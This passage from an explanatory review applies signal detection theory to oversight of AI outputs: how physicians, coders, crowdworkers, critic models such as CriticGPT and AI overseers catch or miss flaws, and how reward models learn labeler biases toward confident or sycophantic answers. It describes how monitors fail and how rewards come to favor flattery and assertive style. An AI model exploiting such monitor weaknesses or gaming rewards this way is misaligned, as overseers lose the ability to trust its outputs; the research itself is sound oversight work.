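People may also reject advice more out of inertia than suspicion, since they can reject it by keeping their first answer. In four of the datasets, one group judged with advice and another without, so the researchers had to infer acceptance from the difference between the groups. Most of the advice came from small classifiers that chose between two labels. Someone reading a long chatbot answer has more to examine and may have no answer of their own to compare with it.

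### Medical text and code

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians left two thirds of the flawed drafts uncorrected on average, and that only one physician addressed the errors in all four. Similar numbers of physicians failed to address each error adequately, from 13 to 15 of the 20, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians.

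The hit rate was thus about 33%, but neither summary gives a false-alarm rate. If the physicians needlessly corrected 2% of the sound drafts, their d′ would be 1.6 and their criterion 1.2, which would make them fairly capable checkers who wanted strong evidence before intervening. If they needlessly corrected 33%, their d′ would be 0. In the survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. That fits a strict criterion, but physicians who couldn't see the errors would presumably have given the same answer.

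The researchers examined the physicians' edits, so they could count unnecessary corrections to the 14 sound drafts, excluding changes of style. Even then, the edits may not show every error the physicians noticed, because a busy physician may see a small mistake and decide it isn't worth fixing.

In another 2025 experiment, described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o, and about 70% did. Some were randomly assigned to see error-free suggestions, and the rest saw suggestions with serious errors inserted on purpose. Those who received the flawed suggestions scored lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial's report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, treats such a drop as evidence of over-reliance.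 But good suggestions probably raised the other group's scores, which would create a gap even if the flawed ones misled nobody. The scores also don't measure how many bad suggestions the physicians rejected or how many good ones they would have rejected.

How well people spot flaws also depends on the kind of flaw. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is far better than the physicians did with replies to patients, perhaps because a misheard word often looks wrong on the page. Omissions are harder to notice because the reviewer has to recognize that something is missing. To a checker who wasn't in the room, a note that leaves out an allergy may look the same as a complete one. If it does, no criterion can separate the two notes, and the checker would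 need a recording or the patient's history.

Flaws in code can be similarly hard to spot. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of earlier studies, describes programs that call nonexistent functions but may be plausible enough to pass basic tests. It also cites a study in which developers with AI assistance were more likely to produce insecure code. Those developers must have let some security flaws through, but the result doesn't show whether they failed to recognize the flaws or never looked for them. Counts of defects in finished code have the same limitation as the physicians' catch rate, and they also don't show how many flaws there were to catch.

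### Accuracy and average ratings

Some researchers combine the hit and false-alarm rates into a single accuracy percentage. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a brain-recording experiment, 27 people each judged 120 items for hallucinations (false content produced by a model) and were right 84% of the time. If half the items were false, that accuracy could come from a d′ of 2 with a neutral criterion, or from a d′ of 3 with a criterion of 1. In the second case, people would miss 31% of the false items, about twice as many as in the first.

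Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of answers that models such as GPT-4 wrote in 2024. Each person saw three accurate answers, three with minor errors and three with major ones. Some also saw three Google results for each question, and others had to run a search themselves. On average, people rated accurate answers highest, followed by those with minor errors and then those with major errors.

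Both kinds of search results lowered the ratings of false answers. Ratings of accurate answers stayed about the same for people who were shown results and rose for people who searched themselves. This suggests better sensitivity, because people who had only become more suspicious would have rated accurate answers lower too. Average ratings aren't enough to calculate d′, because they don't show how far the ratings of true and false answers overlap, but the individual ratings would be enough to draw an ROC curve for each group.

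### Assertive wording and checklists

An influential early study shows how hard it can be to interpret errors without a false-alarm rate. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used models of that time, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked each output for several kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves as experts. Leaving out refusals to answer, the shares marked as factually wrong were:

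| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Experts | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the crowdworkers' rate by the experts' rate. Crowdworkers could have caught that share of the errors only if all their flags were correct and the experts' subset was typical. The experts found more errors in assertive outputs, but crowdworkers reported fewer.

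Assertive wording may have made crowdworkers demand more evidence, or it may have made errors harder for them to recognize. Both explanations can reproduce the published figures. The values below are invented to show this:

| Explanation | Wording | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence demanded | Cautious | 35% | 3.1% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| | Assertive | 8% | 0.2% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
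| Errors harder to recognize | Cautious | 43% | 2% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| | Assertive | 3% | 2% | 0.2 | 2.0 |

(In the second explanation, c again rises without any change in the threshold.)

Matching crowdworkers' and experts' labels output by output would give the missing rates, but the sample is too small for a precise d′. The experts' percentages correspond to about 6 flawed outputs out of 48 with cautious wording and 14 out of 57 with assertive wording. The flaws also differed, because the cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims. A better test would put the same error into a cautious and an assertive version of one text, and include texts without errors in both styles.

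A confident tone may also have persuaded crowdworkers to skip fact-checking and so miss errors that they could easily have confirmed. The instructions told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of outputs however long they searched. Recording their searches would show whether they checked confident outputs less.

Another result from the study looks more like a shift in criterion. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that the model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. A mismatched prompt can't make a response less factual or less consistent, so the bad overall impression apparently made people more willing to report other faults. Since most of the responses were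 factually sound, many of the extra reports were probably false alarms.

The study also tested the effect of a checklist. One group scored each output overall from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. Another group checked for a list of errors before giving an overall score. Without the checklist, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much less effect. With the checklist, overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error. Hosking and colleagues describe this as priming, meaning that looking for particular errors changed what people considered when they judged quality.

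The checklist did not make people consistently harsher, so a general shift in criterion is unlikely. Averaged over the models, scores were 3.59 with the checklist and 3.65 without it in the first experiment, and 3.60 with it and 3.53 without it in the second. People may have noticed more errors, which would be a gain in sensitivity, or they may have noticed the same errors and given them more weight. The stronger correlations could also arise because the people who used the checklist both marked the errors and gave the scores, so anyone who wrongly suspected an error could lower the score to match.

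Planting known errors in the outputs would help separate these explanations. If people with the checklist reported more of the planted errors than people without it, at the same false-alarm rate, the checklist improved detection. If they reported the same number but took off more points for each, it changed their priorities. A third group could read the checklist without filling it in, which would show whether marking the errors was responsible.

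### When models improve

Text from better models may give people fewer clues about its source. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked people to compare a human's and an AI's explanation of the same short story. With GPT-5 instead of GPT-4, d′ fell from 1.36 to 0.77 when the task was to pick the AI's text, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when it was to pick the human's. These figures don't measure how well people find flaws, which is a different task from identifying a text's source.

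Still, they help to show whether low sensitivity comes from missing cues or from people failing to notice cues that are there. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors identified the source with 98% accuracy for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. So most of the cues remained with GPT-5, although people had become much worse at using them. People who said they used chatbots more often were better at identifying GPT-5's text, but not the human's.

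## Does help from an AI raise sensitivity or move the criterion?

Labelers who miss half the flaws in AI outputs might do better with help from another AI, such as a critic model, which reads an output and comments on what is wrong with it. A comment that points to a line of code and explains the bug gives the labeler evidence to check, which should raise d′. A general warning that the model often makes mistakes carries no information about any particular output, so it can only make the labeler more willing to flag every output, which lowers c. An explanation from the model that produced the output can also add evidence, but it can just make the labeler more willing to approve.

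A higher catch rate doesn't show which of these has happened. The teaching experts studied by Dong and colleagues caught 44% of planted errors and flagged 10% of correct ratings. Suppose a critic raised their catch rate to 70%:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| The critic adds evidence | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| The critic only makes them readier to flag | 70% | 27% | 1.13 | 0.04 |

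Experts who gain evidence move straight up to a higher ROC curve, while those who only become readier to flag slide up and to the right along their old one. (The criterion c falls in both cases, because better evidence also moves the midpoint.)

In 2022 OpenAI reported that AI-written critiques helped people spot 45% of the flaws planted in summaries, up from 27% without help. If those people had wrongly faulted 5% of good summaries without the critiques and 12% with them, a looser criterion would explain the whole gain.

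### Using an alarm well

The simplest aid either raises an alarm or stays silent. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describe how an ideal person would use one. An alarm makes a flaw more likely and silence makes it less likely, so the person puts a different base rate into the best-criterion formula in each case. The person therefore uses a lower criterion after an alarm and a higher one after silence.

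Take a labeler with a d′ of 2, a base rate of 10% and errors that are equally bad. The aid catches 84% of flaws, raises an alarm on 16% of sound outputs, and makes its mistakes independently of the labeler's:

| | Chance of a flaw | Best c | Flaws flagged | Sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| After an alarm | 37% | 0.27 | 77% | 10% |
| After silence | 2% | 1.93 | 18% | 0.2% |
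| With the aid, overall | 10% | | 67% | 1.8% |

With the aid, the labeler catches 67% of flaws instead of 46%, without raising more false alarms. The labeler's ability to read the outputs hasn't changed. Sensitivity rises for the labeler and aid together because the labeler lowers the criterion when the aid flags an output, and the aid flags 84% of flawed outputs but only 16% of sound ones. If the aid flagged outputs at random, the labeler would have no reason to move the criterion.

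An approximation that fits the best values Douer and Meyer report is

combined d′ ≈ √(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3·d′ₕ·d′ₐ)

where h is the human and a the aid. In the example it gives 2.6. If the aid showed how strong its evidence was, instead of only an alarm or silence, the best possible value would be √8, or 2.8.

People use such aids less well than this. Douer and Meyer had 60 students sort rectangles into "intact" and "defective" by their length, with a red or green light from an aid. They varied how informative the lengths and the lights were:

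| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best gap between the two criteria | Actual gap | Best combined d′ | Actual combined d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The students with poor evidence and a good aid moved their criterion only about half as far as they should have. They would have done better to always give the answer the aid's light indicated. They got feedback after every trial, which labelers seldom get.

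An aid can also report a confidence level with its answers. The 2025 paper *Beyond Accuracy* uses signal detection theory to show that a less accurate aid can sometimes help people more than a more accurate one, if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

### OpenAI's critic study

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues reported the best-known test of a critic model in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticize Python code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

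Other contractors then reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. In a third arrangement, contractors started from the model's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them. Raters who didn't know the source of each critique judged whether it mentioned the known bug, whether it missed any serious problem, and whether it contained an invented problem or a trivial complaint.

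The models caught far more of the inserted bugs than people did. The comparison with teams used naturally occurring bugs that an earlier labeler had caught. The published charts print no exact rates, but the order is clear:

| Critique by | Coverage of real problems | Invented problems and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | High | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | About as high as CriticGPT alone | In between |

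The teams covered about as many real problems as the model did and invented fewer. A stricter criterion would have reduced both counts, so this is evidence that the teams were more sensitive than the model alone.

McAleese and colleagues also traced something close to an ROC curve for the model. They generated many critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest total of a reward model's score and a bonus for each passage it criticized. Raising the bonus produced longer critiques, which included more real problems and more invented ones. The human-model teams did better than the model alone did at any setting of the bonus.

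It's less clear that the teams were more sensitive than people alone, because they found more real problems but also invented more. Suppose, for illustration, that people alone caught 30% of bugs and invented a problem in 5% of critiques, while teams caught 60% of bugs. The teams would be more sensitive only if they invented problems in fewer than about 19% of critiques. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people more than 60% of the time. A preference for longer lists of problems could produce that result without any gain in sensitivity.

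McAleese and colleagues' explanation for people's poor results is also consistent with a change in criterion. They attribute the results mainly to people writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. A short review may come from a strict criterion or from stopping early. A critic could fix either by prompting people to report more, but only real evidence would fill a gap in knowledge.

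These measures don't give an ordinary d′ because all the evaluation programs contained a known bug. The invented problems were therefore extra complaints about flawed code, not flags on sound code. A test with sound programs would show how often a critic leads people to reject good work. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel outputs after reading about invented problems.

In another test, the critic looked for problems in ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with its critique, and in 24% of cases they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When second labelers checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The critic may have revealed real flaws, but the 24% figure covers only answers the critic had flagged,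 and reading a critique may have made people harsher.

In the cleanest test of sensitivity, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. A general readiness to flag flaws can't help with such a choice. Giving the contractors critiques of both solutions made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was too weak for these problems, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution and the critic had only one attempt to find the bug. The critic was also an early version without the search for better critiques. The result is therefore weak evidence about stronger critics, but it does show that a critic can't raise sensitivity to flaws it doesn't detect.

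### Later critics and fact-checkers

A critique can also replace a person's own search. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed small programs with planted problems, starting some reviews from scratch and others from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4). Developers reported 11.8 problems per program when they started from ChatGPT's review and 7.7 when they started from scratch, but they found a median of 50% of the planted problems in both cases. Two outside developers judged the extra problems that ChatGPT raised to be less serious than the planted ones.

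ChatGPT's reviews already listed 42% of the planted problems on average. If developers had still found half of the rest themselves, they would have caught about 71%. Instead, they mostly kept ChatGPT's comments and stayed near the lines it had flagged. The help therefore seems to have changed where they looked, and perhaps when they stopped, which neither d′ nor c measures directly. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, still cites the experiment as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much, although today's AI reviewers are much stronger than GPT-4.

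The form of the help matters as well. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of its work. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure of its verdict and was right only about 60% of the time:

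| Help shown | People's accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

People who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning followed them too often, so losses on some sentences offset their gains on others. People who saw only the search results and quotations improved where the AI was right and did no worse where it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 69.3% without help.

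The formula for combined sensitivity helps explain why quotations worked better than verdicts. If people and the AI both had neutral criteria and made independent mistakes, even ideal use of the AI's verdicts would have raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, whereas the quotations raised it by four. People could judge the quotations for themselves, even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues report accuracy, not hit and false-alarm rates, so some of the gain could have come from a better-placed criterion.

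The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, the same pool of people judged the full set of sentences without help and were 82.7% accurate, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and a full display with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate. An aid adds evidence only if it shows the labeler something they wouldn't have found alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of oversight methods, likewise stresses how hard it is to help judges who can see the output of an AI that is usually right.

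An AI aid's own sensitivity and criterion can both change, as OpenAI's later code reviewer shows. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms when it could access the whole codebase and run code, which is a gain in sensitivity. Instructions to report as many problems as possible, rather than only the most critical ones, led to fewer missed problems but more false alarms, as a change in criterion does.

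They deliberately chose a strict setting for everyday use, because developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. By their formula, a comment is worth making when the expected saving exceeds the cost of checking it and the expected harm of a false alarm. With p for the chance that the comment is correct, this means

p > (checking cost + false-alarm cost)/(saving + false-alarm cost)

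If missing a real bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10, the reviewer should comment whenever the probability p that the bug is real is above 21%.

In OpenAI's own work, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. Some of those changes may have been unnecessary, and the figure doesn't show what developers do when the reviewer makes no comment. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. An ideal labeler becomes stricter about flagging when the reviewer is silent. But a strict reviewer, which comments only when the evidence is strong, stays silent about many real bugs, so its silence should move the labeler's criterion less.

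### Recommendations and people's criteria

In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, AI recommendations lowered people's criteria. People who explored the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation had a criterion close to that of people working alone (the difference of −0.09 was not significant). They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Everyone's sensitivity improved between the training and test phases, and it improved most among those who explored the evidence without a recommendation.

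Benk and Miller present the task as a stand-in for the work of forensic analysts who search for suspects, but the participants were members of the public. Participants' knowledge of the task predicted their d′ but not their c. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the criterion shift, which goes further than the data. A test would compare how far recommendations move the criteria of knowledgeable people and of others, ideally with real analysts.

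Estimating a single criterion for each person also hides how the criterion changed with the AI's recommendation, which matters most in the theory of aided detection. The AI in the experiment was right 70% of the time, so people should have had a lower criterion when it said the theme was present and a higher one when it said the theme was absent. The average of the two can fall because people followed the AI when it said the theme was present but neglected its advice when it said the theme was absent, or because they became readier to say yes whatever the AI said. Estimating a separate criterion for each kind of recommendation would distinguish these explanations, but the estimates would be very noisy because each person judged only ten puzzles per phase.

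### When the overseer is also an AI

Developers increasingly use one AI to check another, and the checker often sees an account of how the first AI did its work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how such accounts affect five AI overseers. Their paper, *Beyond Accuracy*, has the same main title as the 2025 paper on confidence but is otherwise unrelated. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that met either all of a user's requirements or all but one. The overseer also saw customer reviews, one of which revealed the unmet requirement if there was one, and had to accept or reject the recommendation. The researchers varied only the account and whether each review named its restaurant, and they analyzed 4,551 judgments.

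The table shows the combined results when the reviews did not name their restaurants. A hit is the rejection of a bad recommendation:

| Account of the assistant's work | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| A check of every requirement | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| The same, plus a claim to have rechecked one requirement | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

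The models acting as overseers rejected more good recommendations when given a thorough-looking account. In the most affected model, Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b, wrongful rejections rose from 58% with no account to 96% with a thorough-looking one. Two Anthropic models barely changed.

The stated reason for about 60% of the wrongful rejections was that the model couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Naming the restaurants eliminated this reason, but qwen3-next-80b's false-alarm rate still rose from 25% to 65% as the accounts grew more detailed. In many of the remaining cases, the models counted a requirement as unmet when no review confirmed it.

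Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts moved the criterion but did not change sensitivity. False alarms clearly rose, but the claim about sensitivity is weaker because the overseers caught almost every error. With no misses in about 285 flawed cases, the log-linear correction sets the hit rate at 99.8%, which gives the d′ of 2.68. With ten times as many cases and still no misses, d′ would have been 3.3. The accounts could therefore have lowered sensitivity without the study detecting it, and detecting it would require harder errors.

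No people did these tasks, so the results aren't evidence about human labelers. In the fact-checking experiment, reasoning and verdicts made people too ready to follow the AI, whereas here detailed accounts made some models too ready to reject the assistant's work. The explanations came from a fact-checker in that experiment and from the assistant under review in this one. Giving people the same restaurant tasks, with some violations harder to find, would show whether detailed accounts make them suspicious or trusting.

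## Which labeler errors does a reward model learn?

A reward model can learn to rank outputs correctly from labelers who miss half the flaws, as long as their error rates are the same for every kind of output. If labelers are more lenient toward one style, the model can learn to score that style higher even when it has more flaws.

### The same error rates for every output

Suppose labelers approve or flag single outputs, and the reward is the predicted probability of approval. Labelers approve an output either because it is sound and they correctly pass it, or because it is flawed and they miss the flaw:

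P(approve | output) = (1 − FA) × [1 − P(flaw | output)] + (1 − H) × P(flaw | output)

Collecting terms gives

P(approve | output) = (1 − FA) − (H − FA) × P(flaw | output)

If H and FA are the same for all outputs, this is a straight line that falls as the chance of a flaw rises, as long as H exceeds FA. For labeler A, with rates of .84 and .16, it is .84 − .68 × P(flaw). For the more reluctant labeler B, with rates of .50 and .02, it is .98 − .48 × P(flaw). The table adds a perfect labeler and a weak one with a d′ of 0.5 and a neutral criterion:

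| Labeler | Approval if 5% are flawed | If 20% are | If 40% are | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 95% | 80% | 60% | 80 |
| A | 81% | 70% | 57% | 190 |
| B | 96% | 88% | 79% | 230 |
| Weak | 59% | 56% | 52% | 2,500 |

All four labelers rank the outputs correctly. B's strict criterion changes the offset and scale of the reward by raising every score and narrowing the gaps between them. Low sensitivity narrows the gaps much more. The last column shows how many labels of each kind of output a developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a kind that is flawed 20% of the time and one that is flawed 40% of the time, at the 5% significance level. B misses three times as many flaws as A, which would be a serious failing in someone monitoring a deployed system, but B's labels are almost as useful as A's for training.

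Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version of this formula in which error rates may differ from item to item. They also bound a classifier's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible classifier, when a miss and a false alarm are equally likely on any given item. If ρ is the highest error rate on any item, the excess error on the true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times the excess error on the noisy labels. If every item has the same error rate, that factor is about 1.5 for labeler A and 5 for the weak labeler.

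Constant error rates also allow fair comparisons between reward models. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) shows that the area under the ROC curve computed from such labels is a linear function of the true area, so the better of two reward models still scores higher, apart from chance variation.

A fixed cutoff on the reward is less safe than a ranking. Suppose a developer accepts any output with a predicted approval of at least 85%. With A's labels, no output qualifies, because even one that is certain to be sound has a predicted approval of only 84%. With B's labels, an output qualifies if its chance of a flaw is below 27%.

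### Error rates that depend on style

Now suppose that labelers want more evidence before they flag a confident answer than a plain one:

| Style | Share flawed | H | FA | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | .84 | .16 | 70% |
| Confident | 40% | .50 | .02 | 79% |

Confident answers are flawed twice as often, yet labelers approve more of them. A reward model that predicts these labels accurately will give confident answers higher scores on average, and collecting more labels will make that preference more certain. The labelers' sensitivity is about 2 for both styles, so the reversal comes entirely from the difference in criterion.

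In this example, confident answers would keep their advantage until about 57% of them were flawed. Even if plain answers never contained a flaw, labelers would approve only 84% of them, and confident answers would score higher as long as fewer than 29% were flawed. Part of the advantage comes from false alarms, which lead labelers to reject many plain answers that have no flaw.

A difference in sensitivity can produce almost the same labels as a difference in criterion. If confident wording hid flaws, so that labelers caught only 30% of them and still flagged 16% of sound answers, they would approve 78% of confident answers. The reward model would learn nearly the same preference for confident answers, but to correct the error, labelers would need better evidence rather than a different criterion.

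Hosking and colleagues found such a reversal in their experiment on assertive wording. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors in assertive outputs than in cautious ones, although experts found more in the assertive ones. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' reports would learn to score assertive outputs as more factual, regardless of why the crowdworkers missed the errors.

A milder bias only narrows the gap between good and bad styles. If some labelers judge both styles as A does and the rest are lenient toward confident answers, confident answers rank above plain ones only when the lenient labelers supply more than about 62% of the labels.

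Error rates can also vary between outputs without changing the ranking. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking stays the same if, roughly speaking, labelers make most of their mistakes on borderline items and fewest on clear ones. In one of their tests, they flipped 30% of the labels on handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly on digits that are easy to confuse. A simple classifier trained on these labels was still 94% accurate when measured against the correct labels. The two styles break the condition because labelers can treat a plain answer and a confident one differently even when both are equally likely to contain a flaw.

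Labelers' criteria also shift with the base rate of flaws, and outputs from different models often reach labelers in separate batches. In the earlier example of a new model with a tenth as many flaws, labelers who widened their idea of a flaw approved 68% of the new model's outputs, compared with 70% of the old model's. The labels within each batch would still put outputs in the right order, but if the developer pooled the two batches, the reward model could learn to prefer whatever distinguishes the old model's writing.

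### Comparisons between two outputs

When labelers choose between two outputs, developers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output y a reward r(y) and sets

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

This formula closely resembles the earlier one for forced choice, but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Training a reward model then amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Adding the same number to every reward does not change any of the probabilities.

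A labeler's general readiness to flag therefore cancels, as it did in the forced-choice formula. A criterion that depends on style does not. Let s(y) be 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a plain one, and let b be the advantage that labelers give to confidence. They then choose y with probability

σ(r*(y) − r*(y′) + b[s(y) − s(y′)])

where r* is the reward that their choices would imply if they treated the styles alike. The model that fits these choices best has the reward r*(y) + b × s(y). The advantage b cancels when both answers have the same style and remains when they differ.

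The two styles show how much this can matter. Suppose labelers with a d′ of 2 compare a plain answer with a confident one and give the confident one an advantage of one standard deviation, which is about the difference between A's and B's criteria:

| Pair | Share of pairs | Confident chosen, no advantage | Confident chosen, with advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound or both flawed | 56% | 50% | 76% |
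| Only the confident answer flawed | 32% | 8% | 24% |
| Only the plain answer flawed | 12% | 92% | 98% |
| All pairs | 100% | 42% | 62% |

When only one answer in a pair is flawed, labelers still usually pick the sound one. Their errors come mainly from favoring confidence in the many pairs where the answers are equally good or bad, which is enough to reverse the overall preference. A labeler who favors the answer on the left makes the same errors, but a developer can neutralize those by showing each answer equally often on either side. Switching sides doesn't neutralize a bias toward confidence, because the confident style is part of the answer.

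A reward model can learn labelers' bias toward agreement with the user, just as it can learn their bias toward confidence. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes labelers who favor answers that endorse a user's false belief. It shows that a measure of this bias in the comparisons predicts when the learned reward will favor agreement over correctness. Training a model to maximize that reward can then enlarge the error.

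### Tests with deliberately wrong labels

Experiments support the claim that random errors mainly increase the number of labels needed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test with 300,000 comparisons in which 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The trend the theory predicts still appeared, though slightly less clearly, and the researchers suspect more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out.

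Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, studied labels that record how much better one output is, on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their reward model learns a set of thresholds ζ along with the rewards. If the reward difference between two outputs is s, then

P(rating at or below level k) = σ(ζₖ − s)

Each threshold works like the boundary between two confidence ratings, which is a criterion in signal detection theory. If all labelers became reluctant to call anything "significantly better" or "significantly worse", the outer thresholds could move outward while the rewards stayed the same.

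To test this, the researchers corrupted part of a dataset called HelpSteer2 in two ways. They either moved a label by one level or replaced it with a random one. The table shows how often the resulting reward models ranked the better output higher on RewardBench, a standard test:

| Share of labels corrupted | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
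| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues moved each label up or down one level with equal probability. They call this a systematic shift and conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic bias. But a real change of criterion would move labels in a consistent way, whereas these changes largely average out. The changes also never reverse a preference, since moving "slightly better" down one level gives a tie, while a random label reverses a preference three times in seven. The experiment therefore shows that small errors in the strength of a preference do little harm and that frequent errors in its direction do a lot. It used one language model and one dataset, and the thresholds were symmetric, so they couldn't have absorbed a general preference for the output shown first.

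Another experiment comes closer to a uniform change of criterion, because it made one kind of error more common than the other. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced the ratings in three datasets to two classes and flipped some labels. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, their model explained 78.3% of the variance in the correct labels when they had flipped 10% of each class. When they flipped 10% of one class and 20% of the other, it explained 77.7% or 78.2%, depending on which class had more errors. This is what the formula predicts. However, their training method discards suspicious labels, so ordinary training might do worse.

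Neither experiment made the errors depend on style, which is the case where the theory predicts serious trouble.

### Preferences that go beyond the labels

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models trained on the Skywork v0.2 comparison dataset for preferences about five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it. Both answers in a pair had therefore been rewritten, and they differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority view.

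The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of pairs on average, and in more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. On average, the amount of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's choices. But the models mostly agreed with people on list formatting.

The training data leaned the same way for some features. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, labelers had chosen the answer with lists 65.5% of the time when only one answer used them, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can turn slight imbalances in their data into much stronger preferences.

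Some of this magnification comes from the counting method. A reward model always picks the output with the higher score. If it learned only that jargon wins 54.4% of the time, it would give jargon a bonus of about 0.18, and that bonus would decide every pair in which the answers were otherwise equal. A slight lean in the labels would then appear as a 100% preference. The size of the score differences would better show whether the models had exaggerated the lean.

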